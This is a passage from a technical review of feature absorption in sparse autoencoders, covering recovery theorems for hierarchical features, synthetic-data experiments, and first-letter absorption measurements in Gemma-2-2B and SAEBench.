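Theorem 3 can't guarantee the children's directions because several dictionaries describe a hierarchy equally well. Let P be the parent and C the child. For any number λ ≥ 0,

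z_P a_P + z_C a_C = (z_P + λz_C) a_P + z_C (a_C − λa_P)

The right side has a stronger parent activation and a child direction with some of the parent subtracted. For example, with λ = 0.5, an input with 0.4 of "pet" and 0.6 of "cat" becomes 0.7 of "pet" and 0.6 of "cat minus half of pet". Each latent still activates on the same inputs as before. Adding λz_C never activates the parent where it was off, because the child is never present without the parent. An SAE latent could therefore detect cats perfectly even though its decoder direction fails a cosine similarity test.

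Negative values of λ turn the same identity into absorption. Writing δ for −λ gives

z_P a_P + z_C a_C = (z_P − δz_C) a_P + z_C (a_C + δa_P)

which is the dial from the absorption proof by Chanin and colleagues. The parent's activation must not go below zero. In the example, δ = 0.5 leaves 0.1 of "pet", which is allowed, but δ = 1 would require −0.2. If the child can be any number of times stronger than the parent, every positive δ fails on some input. Peng and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, and it is why their version of the identity has only λ ≥ 0.

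Without the assumption, absorption is possible again. If the child is never more than r times as strong as the parent, δ can take any value up to 1/r. When δ is below 1/r, the parent latent is weaker than it should be but still activates on every member of the family. When δ = 1/r, it switches off on inputs where the child is r times as strong as the parent. Chanin and colleagues fixed all strengths at 1 in their toy data, so r = 1, and at δ = 1 the parent latent is off on every input with the child.

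It isn't obvious which case is closer to a real language model. A model may well represent "animal" strongly whenever it represents "dog", which would make the assumption false.

### Do the theorems contradict each other?

Dorrell proved that having a complete parent latent and a separate child latent is never optimal, but under Theorem 3 a good dictionary has both. These results can both be true. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that recovery results that seem to conflict often differ in the decoder, the distribution of feature strengths or the error allowed.

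| | Chanin and colleagues | Dorrell | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What training minimizes | Error plus L1 penalty | Error plus L1 penalty | Error alone, with at most K active latents |
| Feature strengths | All equal to 1 | Any | Spread between 0 and 1; the child can be stronger |
| Parent without a child | Common | Possible | Never |
| Parent, child and their mixture in one dictionary | Not considered | Allowed | Excluded |
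| Result for a strict hierarchy | Absorption lowers the loss | A complete parent and separate child are not optimal | Parent and children recovered if common enough |

The training objective has the most effect on whether a larger dictionary recovers the broad feature. When the objective allows exactly K active features, activating "pet" and "cat" together adds no penalty, because K is large enough to include every feature in the input. An L1 objective penalizes both activations.

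A rough calculation shows the effect on the same data. Suppose "pet" and "cat" have independent strengths between 0 and 1, and the cat latent is tilted slightly towards "pet", so that its direction is cat + ε pet. The pet latent can then be weaker, which lowers Dorrell's penalty by about λε on the average cat input, where λ is now the penalty weight. When "pet" is very faint, the pet latent would have to be negative to reconstruct the input exactly. It stays at zero instead, which adds an average error of ε³/12. For a small enough tilt, the reduction in the penalty is larger than this error. The net reduction is greatest at about ε = 2√λ, where the pet latent is off on a fraction of roughly √λ of the cat inputs, or about one in ten when λ = 0.01. Without the penalty, any tilt only adds error.

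So variable strengths don't prevent absorption under an L1 penalty, but they can make it much milder than in the toy data with fixed strengths. The gaps in this example occur on the cats for which the model represents "pet" most weakly.

The ban on cancelling latents explains the disagreement about very wide SAEs. In his argument for endless splitting, Dorrell adds a latent that points directly at a mixture, such as (pet + cat)/√2. But pet + cat − √2 × (that mixture) is zero, so the three latents cancel, and Peng and colleagues exclude any dictionary that contains all of them. Ordinary SAE training has no such rule, so a TopK SAE can learn the mixture. Setting k too low encourages this, because one active latent can then replace two.

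The theory also barely covers the case in which absorption is easiest to recognize. In Theorem 3's data, a parent never appears without a child, so there are no sentences about pets in general. Such sentences keep the latent for an absorbed parent in the dictionary, where it activates on every example of the parent except those of the children that absorbed it.

### How much the guarantee covers

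Even when its assumptions hold, Theorem 2's guarantee covers a smaller share of the dictionary as the dictionary grows. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the number of guaranteed features grows in proportion to m^(1 − 1/α). For α = 2 this is the square root of m, so quadrupling the number of latents in an SAE doubles the number of guaranteed features and halves the guaranteed share of its latents.

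The constant C is a bigger problem, because following the proof with K = 32 gives a value above 10^3000. No feature can be present in more than 100% of inputs, so at that value the theorem applies only when the dictionary leaves out practically nothing. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is loose, and trained SAEs in their simulations recover many more features than it guarantees. The theorems support the prediction that a lost parent should eventually return, but they don't give the width at which it will.

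Nobody knows the right k for a real model either. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) proves that if an SAE activates fewer latents, on average, than there are features in the input, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the reconstruction error. One of the paper's toy models had 50 features, with an average of 11 active, but the SAE was limited to 5 active latents. An SAE built from the true features had a mean squared error of 4.88, while a trained SAE whose latents mixed features together reached 2.73. Under such a limit, training would move an SAE away from a clean parent latent even if it started with one.

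One proposed way to estimate the right L0, the average number of latents active per input, is to measure the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. Mixed latents contain pieces of the same features, so their directions are more alike. In the toy model, the similarity was lowest at the correct L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 under 100.

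This method is better at ruling out L0 values that are too low than at finding the best one, because the similarity can stay almost flat over a wide range. There may not be a single best value. At an L0 of 750, some latents in a Gemma SAE seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed. Theorem 2 assumes that every input has the same number of features, but a short factual question presumably has fewer than a long paragraph.

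Correcting k late in training may not help. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started a toy SAE at an L0 of 2 and gradually raised it to the correct 11, many latents stayed wrong. Starting at 20 and lowering L0 to 11 worked.

### Concepts that may not be single directions

All of this assumes that each feature is one direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that many concepts are instead curves or surfaces, which they call manifolds. Days of the week lie around a loop, for example, and colours form a curved surface. The curves matter to the model's behaviour. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from one day's typical position to the next day's, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly.

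An SAE could represent a loop with a small fixed group of latents that together span the space it lies in, or it could tile the loop, using different latents for different stretches. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and mostly found that many overlapping latents tiled each curve. The SAEs needed far more latents to reconstruct a curve well than the curve had dimensions. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit and so activated once a decade, while others responded to the decade.

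If a concept is a curve, it has no fixed list of children. The recovery principle depends on the SAE running out of new features to learn, but a wider SAE can always cut a curve into shorter pieces. The parent feature may be less affected by this problem. If the centre of the loop for days lies away from the origin, all seven days share a component, which a latent for "day of the week" could represent.

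Peng and colleagues reply that curves are compatible with atoms. They took the 366 dates from January 1 to December 31 and measured how strongly each date activated twelve month-related latents from an SAE with 131,072 latents. Plotting the main patterns of variation in these activations, without using the decoder directions, still produced a curved shape. Eight colour latents also produced a curved shape for 374 colours. The shape can therefore come from which latents activate together, even if every latent is a single direction.

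This answers the claim that curves rule out atoms, but it isn't evidence that the month latents are atoms. The researchers chose the latents by inspection, and tiling would also produce twelve latents that each cover one stretch of the year. A wider SAE could help distinguish the two explanations, because atoms for months should stay as they are, while tiles should shrink to weeks or days.

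## Experiments on synthetic data with a known hierarchy

The theorems describe good dictionaries, but a trained SAE may not find one. To see what training does to a parent feature, researchers generate synthetic data. They choose a direction for each feature, decide which features are present in each sample and how strongly, and add up the directions scaled by those strengths. They then train an SAE on the resulting vectors and compare its latents with the original features. They can also change one property of the data, such as whether one feature depends on another, and train again.

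### Building a hierarchy into the data

Without a hierarchy, the data-generating program switches each feature on independently with a fixed probability. A hierarchy adds the rule that a child can be on only when its parent is on. Researchers have implemented this rule in different ways. Chanin and colleagues restrict the child to samples that contain the parent but keep its overall frequency the same. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, draws parent and child separately and removes the child wherever the parent is missing, which also makes the child much rarer. Peng and colleagues use the families of their Theorem 3, where a parent always appears with exactly one of its two children. In the other two designs, a parent often appears alone.

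### Four features

Chanin and colleagues built a toy model with four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions, each with strength 1. Feature 0 is present in 25% of samples, and features 1, 2 and 3 in 5% each. They trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on 100 million samples. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly, with one latent per feature.

They then allowed feature 1 to appear only together with feature 0, still in 5% of samples. The latent for feature 0 kept the correct decoder direction but stayed off whenever feature 1 was present. The decoder direction of the latent for feature 1 combined both features. The autoencoder recovered features 2 and 3 as cleanly as before. Since the average number of features per sample was the same in both runs, the dependence between features 0 and 1 must have caused the change. As a detector of feature 0, its latent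 has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8, which gives an F1 of 0.89. It misses only a fifth of cases because feature 0 has one child here and usually appears without it.

In a variation, the parent's strength varied from sample to sample (with a variance of 0.1). The parent latent then stayed weakly active on some samples that contained the child:

| Parent strength | Child strength | Parent latent's activation | Child latent's activation |
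|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

If the child latent's decoder direction has length 1, an activation of 1.27 that supplies the child at full strength also supplies about 0.78 of the parent. The parent latent supplies the rest, so it has nothing to add when the parent's strength is below 0.78. The gap therefore occurs in the samples where the parent is weakest, as expected for an L1 penalty with variable strengths.

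Absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy either. When 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent, the parent latent's activation still dropped from 1 to 0.67 on samples that contained both. The child latent carried about a third of the parent's direction, so the SAE wrongly added some of the parent to samples that contained only the child. The parent latent still activated whenever the parent was present, so counting every activation above zero would have missed the absorption. A few exceptions to the hierarchy, like "hot dog", seem only to make absorption milder.

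Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty. Their data had 12 features. The parent was present in 40% of samples, the child in 60% of those, and each of the other ten features in 15% of all samples. On average, each sample therefore had 2.14 features, but the SAE could use only 2 (k = 2). Even a slightly low k can make an SAE mix features, so this run doesn't show that BatchTopK SAEs absorb parent features when k is right.

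### Too many latents, or too few

In the four-feature model, the SAE had as many latents as features. *Broken Latents*, a blog post that extends the model, covers cases where the numbers differ. It also tests tied SAEs, in which each latent's encoder row equals its decoder direction. Absorption requires the two to differ, because the parent latent's encoder has to subtract the child feature and its decoder must not. Tying them removed absorption from the four-feature model.

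One experiment had four independent features, each present in 20% of samples, and an SAE with eight latents, so ideally four latents would never activate. In the ordinary, untied SAE, only two of the surplus latents died. A third duplicated another latent, and the fourth represented features 0 and 1 together. When both features were present, the combined latent activated and the two separate ones stayed off. So an L1 penalty with spare latents produced these gaps even without a hierarchy, as Dorrell's theory suggests it should. In a tied SAE, four latents were correct and the other four died, both in this setup and when feature 0 became the parent of features 1 and 2.

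Tied SAEs did worse with too few latents. The next experiment had 20 features of different strengths and frequencies but only five latents. An SAE lowers its error most by representing the features with the highest product of frequency and squared strength, here features 4 to 8. When the features were independent, both tied and untied SAEs learned those five. Then feature 6, which had the highest product, became the parent of features 5 and 7. The tied SAE represented all three with two blended latents and used the freed latent for feature 3. The parent no longer had its own latent, even though leaving it out would have raised the error more than leaving out any other feature.

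Adding a loss term that penalized weak activations gave features 5 and 7 clean latents again, but feature 6 still had none. The term may have made it hard for the latent on feature 3 to move to feature 6. When the SAE had only one latent, it learned the parent mixed with its children, an effect called feature hedging.

### Too few active latents

The dictionary can also have enough latents but be allowed to activate too few at once. The 50-feature experiment in *Sparse but Wrong* showed that mixed latents can then reconstruct the data better than the true ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also ran a smaller version that shows which features get mixed. It has five features, each present in 40% of samples, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others, which are otherwise unrelated.

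A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. Another SAE started at the correct solution but moved away from it when trained with an L0 of 1.8, and its latents for features 1 to 4 each picked up a component of feature 0's direction. That component was negative when the correlations were negative, and absent when there was no correlation. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

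None of these features is a strict parent of another. But a parent and its child are correlated by definition, so a low L0 should push the parent's direction into the child's latent. The worked example in the paper's proof is a hierarchy, because feature 2 never appears without feature 1. Feature 1 appears alone in 40% of samples and with feature 2 in another 40%. If only one latent can be active and both features have strength 1, separate latents for the two features leave a mean squared error of 0.4. Replacing the feature 1 latent with an equal blend of the two features halves the error to 0.2. The absorbed solution, which has one latent for feature 1 and one for the sum of both features, would reduce it to zero.

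In the 50-feature model, which has a true L0 of 11, an L0 of 5 affected every latent, while an L0 of 18 left many of them correct. The right L0 also depended on the dictionary width. An SAE with 25 latents can represent only about half of the 50 features, and the 25 most common features contribute an average of 7.6 active features per sample. Its latents were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6, although some hedging remained. If small and large SAEs are compared at the same k, a k that suits the small one can therefore be too low for the large one. Broad features may then disappear mainly because k is too low, rather than because the SAE is wider.

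### Simulated families of three

Peng and colleagues ran simulations to see how closely trained SAEs follow their recovery principle. In the hierarchical version, 3,072 features in 512 dimensions form 1,024 families, each with a parent and two children. Every sample contains eight features from four families, and some families appear far more often than others. Feature strengths vary independently between 0 and 1. They trained TopK SAEs with 128 to 3,072 latents on about a billion samples each, and varied k from 1 to 32.

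They counted a family as recovered by activation only if the parent and both children each had a separate latent that detected them with an F1 of at least 0.8. For recovery by direction, they first removed the parent's component from both the true and learned child directions, because Theorem 3 does not determine that component.

They also measured persistence, meaning whether a latent had a close match in every wider SAE. With k at the correct value of 8 and a moderately uneven distribution of frequencies, 92% to 99% of the latents at each width persisted when matched by when they activated. When matched by decoder direction, 61.5% persisted from the narrowest SAE, rising to 91.8% at a width of 2,048. Many latents in the narrow SAEs therefore activated on the right samples, but their directions changed in wider SAEs. Hedged latents and latents for child features would both behave this way.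 Setting k far too low harmed activation patterns most.

These figures look very different from the four-feature result, where training reliably put a gap in the parent. But the experiments differ in at least three ways, any of which could prevent the gap: the families have variable strengths, a parent never appears alone, and a TopK SAE has no L1 penalty to reduce. A more informative test would use a TopK SAE with the correct k on data where the parent often appears alone. The BatchTopK run with 12 features comes closest, but its k was slightly too low. Persistence also compares SAEs only with one another, so a latent with the same gap at every width would still count as persistent.

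### A benchmark with 16,384 features

Most toy models are far smaller than a language model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger standard synthetic dataset, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 four-level trees, each with one feature at the top and 4, 16 and 64 on the levels below. A child can be present only when its parent is, and at most one child of any parent can be present at a time. The generator raises the children's sampling rates so that requiring the parent doesn't make them too rare. A sample contains 34 features on average.

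A child's strength also scales with its parent's. Most strengths vary by only about a tenth of their average, so a parent and child usually appear in roughly the same proportion. One mixed latent can then reconstruct both quite well, which makes the benchmark a harder test for parents than the simulated families are.

The benchmark has two main scores. The first, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs latents with true features one to one and averages the cosine similarities of their directions. The second treats each latent as a detector of the feature closest to its decoder direction and averages the F1 scores. The researchers trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents each, at L0 values from 15 to 45:

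- Matryoshka SAEs had the highest MCC and the highest F1, which peaked at about 0.88, although they reconstructed the data poorly.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs were nearly equal and came out in between on both scores and reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but poor scores.
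- Standard L1 SAEs did poorly on every measure in a version with deeper trees, where the other types kept the same order.

Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision. Linear probes for the 4,096 most frequent features reached a mean F1 of 0.974, well above the best SAE's score.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't report scores for parents and children separately, so the benchmark gives little evidence about what happens to broad features. An average F1 of 0.88 could mean that all latents are slightly wrong, or that most are nearly perfect and the parents have large gaps. Scores by level would be easy to compute, since the generator records which features are parents. The errors may also have causes other than hierarchy. The SAEs have a quarter as many latents as there are features, which encourages hedging, and the feature directions overlap. The published variations make the trees deeper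 but don't include a version without trees.

### An experiment where SAEs recovered almost nothing

Plascencia ran an experiment that the MAIS research agenda had already specified as open problem O43, to find out when an SAE recovers the true features and when it merges a parent with its child. The data have 256 features in 64 dimensions, grouped into 128 pairs, and the share of pairs that are nested varies from none to all. The SAEs are plain ones with a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty. The full grid combines 11 nesting levels, 5 penalty weights and 3 dictionary widths, with 20 random starts for each of the 165 combinations.

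Recovery required each of the 256 features to have its own latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 between the two. A latent counted as a merge if it was almost exactly a combination of two features and not too close to either one. An absorbed child latent pointing midway between parent and child would count as a merge.

Plascencia trained 200 SAEs for ten of the combinations, following the protocol exactly, and found no full recovery and no merges. Only 0.42% of the features had a matching latent of their own. In a typical run, the median feature had a cosine similarity between 0.5 and 0.7 with its closest latent. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but in most combinations the SAEs used between 75 and 125 latents per sample, counting even tiny activations. The data had only 64 dimensions and contained at most 8 features per sample on average. Plascencia calls this outcome a "diffuse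 phase".

Doubling the training time for one combination changed almost nothing. An ordinary small-batch optimizer reached the same result about 64 times faster, so Plascencia used it to train SAEs for the whole grid. These 3,300 runs also produced no full recovery and no merges, although the 1,100 SAEs with only 128 latents could not have recovered all 256 features.

Nesting made little difference. At the strongest penalty, the median best cosine similarity was 0.58 with no nested pairs, 0.58 with half the pairs nested and 0.47 with all of them nested. The small decline may not come from nesting, because a nested child is 32 times rarer than an ordinary feature in this design. In the full grid, the best share of matched features was 4.6% with no nesting and 4.5% with full nesting.

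The SAEs also failed when no features were nested, so there were hardly any clean parent latents for nesting to damage. The experiment shows that a plain SAE can reconstruct this data without finding its features. It doesn't show how nesting affects a parent that an SAE would otherwise have found, so it isn't evidence that hierarchy is harmless.

### Does the L1 design explain the failure?

The plain L1 penalty may explain part of this result, but it can't explain all of it, since the same kind of SAE recovered four independent features perfectly. The penalty shrinks every activation, and at the highest penalty weight the latents matched the features less well while more latents were active.

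The data are also much more crowded. Suppose a sample contains K features of equal strength with random directions in d dimensions. Together they produce a false signal along the direction of any absent feature, with a typical size of √(K/d), compared with 1 for a feature that is present. The false signal is zero in the four-feature model, because the directions are perpendicular, about 0.13 in the simulated families, and up to 0.35 in Plascencia's data. With about 250 absent features, several will usually look present by chance, and a standard encoder cannot correct for this.

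Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used even more crowded data, with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 present at once, which gives √(K/d) = 0.45. Their SAEs also had 3,200 latents, with a target L0 of 20. When all the features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Yet these three types explained about 67% of the variance.

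So crowding alone doesn't make recovery impossible, and the training method matters a great deal. But dropping the L1 penalty isn't enough, because BatchTopK has no such penalty and failed too. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the fixed limit on active latents per sample leaves TopK SAEs with fewer alternative solutions. Training TopK SAEs on Plascencia's data would be worthwhile and wouldn't take long, since 20 plain SAEs took less than ten minutes with small batches.

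When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. The data in this study had no hierarchy, but the pattern fits the recovery principle, which should favour parent features if nothing else interferes.

### The designs compared

In the table, sparsity is the number of features present per sample. The last column shows what happened to parent features, or to features in general where the data had no parents.

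| Study | Features (dimensions) | Features per sample | √(K/d) | SAE type | Outcome for parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues, main model | 4 (50) | 0.4 | 0 | L1 | Latent off whenever the child is present |
| *Broken Latents*, five latents | 20 (50) | About 3 | 0 | Tied, L1 | No latent of its own |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, small model | 5 (20) | 2 | 0 | BatchTopK | No parents; correlated features mix if L0 is too low |
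| Peng and colleagues | 3,072 (512) | 8 | 0.13 | TopK | Not separated; 92–99% of all latents persist by activation |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, benchmark | 16,384 (768) | 34 | 0.21 | Five types | Not separated; best mean F1 about 0.88 |
| Plascencia | 256 (64) | 4 to 8 | 0.25–0.35 | L1 | No full recovery, no merges |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 (100) | 20 | 0.45 | Four types | No parents; TopK recovers 99.9% at equal frequencies, the others almost none |

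Damage to a parent feature is clearest in the smallest models, where hierarchy is the only possible source of error. In larger models, too many things change at once to tell how much of the error comes from hierarchy.

### How real features may differ

Synthetic experiments can show that absorption happens under certain conditions, but nobody knows which conditions hold in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they had to choose the number of features, the correlations and the depth of the hierarchy without knowing the true values. They regard their benchmark as a minimum standard, reasoning that an SAE that fails when every feature is a linear direction is unlikely to do better when some aren't. This is reasonable as long as the synthetic data aren't harder than real data in some other way.

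It's difficult to say whether they are. Gemma-2-2B has activation vectors with 2,304 entries, and its SAEs did best on labelled tasks at an L0 of about 200. If roughly 200 features are present on each token, √(K/d) is about 0.29, which is between the values for the benchmark and for the more crowded of Plascencia's datasets. But that L0 is an estimate from SAEs, and a model may arrange its features so that those that often appear together interfere less than random directions would.

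The most important unknowns about parent features are how often the model represents a broad concept without any of its subcategories, and whether the strengths of parent and child vary independently. The four-feature model and the simulated families are built on opposite assumptions about both, and they give opposite results. Measuring these properties in a real model would require already knowing its features.

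Tied SAEs removed absorption from the four-feature toy model, but *Broken Latents* reports similar problems in tied SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. The penalty on weak activations didn't work well there either. It relies on a gap between a latent's strong activations, which come from its main feature, and its weak ones, which come from other features mixed into it. The paper suggests that the two overlap in a real model.

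## First-letter tests in language models

Nobody has a list of the true features in a language model, but researchers can test an SAE on a hierarchy whose labels are undisputed, such as words grouped by first letter. Every word has a known first letter, so "starts with S" is the parent of "short" and every other S word. This hierarchy has no exceptions like "hot dog", which isn't a kind of dog, and a program can quickly label the whole vocabulary.

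The test is fair only if the model represents the parent concept, which here is the token's first letter. A language model receives each token as an ID number, not as letters, so it has to learn spelling from its training text. Chanin and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B is good at naming a token's first letter, however long the token is.

Strictly speaking, the feature "starts with S" never appears alone, since every S token is some particular token. But Zhang and colleagues counted 168,964 tokens made only of English letters in Gemma's vocabulary, about ten times the number of latents in an SAE of width 16k. Such an SAE has no latent for most S words, so in practice the parent feature often appears without a child that has its own latent. A wider SAE has room for more word latents, and each one can absorb the first-letter feature.

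### Finding a latent for each letter

Chanin and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma-2-2B. They tested all the residual stream SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. Each prompt contained a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by an unsolved one for a new word. The researchers recorded the activation vector at the new word, trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words, and kept the other 20% for testing.

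For each letter, they then looked for the latent whose encoder row had the highest cosine similarity with the probe. Usually one or two latents stood out. Picking the best single latent with a sparse probe gave nearly the same results, so a bad choice of latent probably doesn't explain the low scores.

No SAE matched the probe. The letter latents had their best average F1 at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and 50 to 100 in the later layers. Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with a high L0. The best L0 also depended on the letter, and for a rare letter like Z it was the lowest available.

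Low recall could mean that the letter has split between two or more latents. To check, Chanin and colleagues used k-sparse probing. They trained an L1-penalized probe on all the latents, kept the k latents with the largest weights, and trained a new probe on those alone, for k from 1 to 15. If one more latent raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted it as a split.

In one SAE at layer 0, adding a second latent raised F1 for the letter L by about 0.08, because one latent responds to lowercase l and the other to capital L. Each further latent added less than 0.01, and for N even the second latent made little difference. Any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 would have identified a split for L and none for N. Such splits were more common in sparser SAEs. They may reflect an error in the label rather than in the SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) suggests that a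 model might represent "is the letter L" as two features, one for lowercase and one for capitals.

### The word "short"

Feature splitting doesn't explain every case where a first-letter latent fails to activate. In a layer 3 SAE with 16k latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it doesn't activate on "short", even though the probe detects the S and the model can spell the word. Latent 1085 activates instead, and it responds to "short", "SHORT" and other forms of the same word.

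The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 activates about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the S direction as latent 6510 would have.

To find out whether the model uses this S component, Chanin and colleagues ablated the latents on "short" one at a time. That means they set a latent's activation to zero, let the model finish its computation, and measured the change in

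m = (logit of the correct letter) − (average logit of the other 25 letters)

where a logit is the raw score that the model gives to a possible next token. They also added the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so that inserting the SAE didn't itself change the model's answer. Ablating latent 1085 lowered m by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5.

This result alone doesn't prove absorption, because latent 1085 also encodes that the word is "short", and the model might infer the first letter from that. So the researchers removed the probe direction from the latent's contribution and ablated only what was left. The effect disappeared, so the model was using the S component of the "short" latent, as the absorption theory predicts.

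### The absorption rate

One word in one SAE shows that absorption can happen, but not how often. Chanin and colleagues count a word as absorbed if it meets all of these conditions:

- The probe identifies the letter correctly, but the letter's main latent and any split latents are all silent.
- Ablating some other latent lowers m more than ablating any other, by a margin of at least 1.0.
- That latent has a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025.

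The absorption rate is then

absorption rate = absorbed words / words that the probe classifies correctly

Suppose that the probe correctly identifies 1,000 S words, the S latents miss 150 of them, and 60 of those misses meet the other two conditions. The absorption rate is then 6%, and recall on these words is 85%. The other 90 misses could have a different cause, or they could be absorption that the definition excludes.

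To save time, the researchers estimated the ablation effects with integrated gradients, a method that sums gradients instead of rerunning the model for every latent. If a letter had more than 200 misses, they sampled 200. The thresholds don't seem to matter much. They say that any margin between 0.5 and 3.0 would work about as well as 1.0, and that the cosine threshold mainly avoids running ablations on latents clearly unrelated to the letter.

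They found absorption in every SAE they tested. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs, varied widely between letters, and showed no clear pattern across layers. They also trained their own L1 SAEs on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs on the Llama model. These had absorption too, so it isn't specific to Gemma or JumpReLU.

In another experiment, the researchers tried to make the model give a wrong first letter by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. This worked better with 16k latents than with 65k, which fits the finding about width. Even in the best layers, 7 to 9, the model's answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others, as expected if the letter latent represents the letter for only some words.

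The absorption rate is probably an underestimate. It leaves out words where several latents share the absorbed direction, because no single latent then has a dominant effect. It also leaves out words where the letter latent is still weakly active, as the parent latent was in the toy model with variable strengths. Chanin and colleagues chose a strict definition to establish that absorption exists.

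The measure also stops working in late layers. At around layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, attention moves information about the first letter from the word's position to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. From there on, ablating a latent at the word's position has almost no effect, so the measured rate would be close to zero even if the SAE absorbed every letter. The published rates therefore cover only layers 0 to 17.

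### A version that works in every layer

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, replaced the ablation with a calculation. For each word, they add up how much of the probe direction the letter's main latents supply (M) and how much the other latents supply (A). If the main latents supply less than the model's own activation contains, the word's score is

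absorption score = A / (A + M)

and otherwise it is 0. If the letter latent supplies 2 units and other latents supply 6, the score is 0.75, while the original rate would not count the word at all because the letter latent is active. The final figure is the average over all words that the probe gets right. (The published charts show 1 minus this figure, so that higher is better.)

This version is faster, covers all layers and includes partial absorption. But it no longer shows that the model uses the absorbed direction, only that a probe can read it. It may also overstate absorption, because the published settings let any number of other latents count towards A, however little each contributes. Dozens of latents that point slightly towards S could together produce a noticeable score. SAEBench's software therefore also reports "full absorption", which requires the main latents to be almost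 inactive and another latent to supply a substantial part of the letter's direction.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. On Gemma-2-2B, absorption got worse with width for every standard type, and a higher L0 reduced it. Matryoshka SAEs, designed to keep broad features, got only slightly worse with width. Absorption also got worse with width in Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents, on both Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B. The results looked different on Pythia-160M, perhaps because this much smaller model doesn't represent spelling well enough for the test to be informative.

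Peng, Kleinberg and Garg predict that the broad feature will return, but there is no sign of this even at a million latents. This is weaker evidence against their theory than it looks, because the comparisons hold L0 roughly constant across widths. In synthetic data, the right L0 was higher for wider SAEs, so the widest SAEs may have had too few active latents. The SAEs in the main SAEBench collection were also all trained on 500 million tokens, regardless of width, which may not be enough for the largest.

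It isn't clear how noisy these scores are. Chanin audited SAEBench and found two of its other tests unfit for comparing SAEs, but left out the absorption test because it diagnoses one specific fault and doesn't measure general quality.

### Wider, or just too sparse?

Zhang and colleagues measured full absorption in 36 of the SAEBench SAEs, all at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where a probe identifies the first letter with 0.958 accuracy. They used SAEBench's thresholds, which require another latent to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe and to supply at least 40% of the letter's direction. Their detailed results for five SAEs separate the effect of width from the effect of L0.

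| SAE | Precision of the letter latent | F1 of the letter latent | How often it is active when a narrower latent is | Words absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4k latents, L0 of 40 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 65% | 4% |
| TopK, 65k latents, L0 of 40 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 41% | 41% |
| TopK, 65k latents, L0 of 160 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 91% | 3% |
| TopK, 65k latents, L0 of 640 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 99% | 0% |
| ReLU with L1, 65k latents, L0 of 187 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 65% | 12% |

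The first two rows differ only in width. In the wider SAE, the letter latent is more precise but covers far fewer words, and absorption rises from 4% to 41%. Raising the wide SAE's L0 to 160 nearly removes absorption and partly restores F1. This is roughly what Peng and colleagues would predict for an SAE whose k was too low, although the letter latent is still worse than the small SAE's.

Researchers who picked the SAE with the lowest absorption rate would get a very poor letter detector, as the row for an L0 of 640 shows. The letter latent in that row is almost always active when it should be, but it is also active on at least half of the words for about nine different letters. It has no gaps because it responds to nearly everything, like the latent for living things in the earlier animal example.

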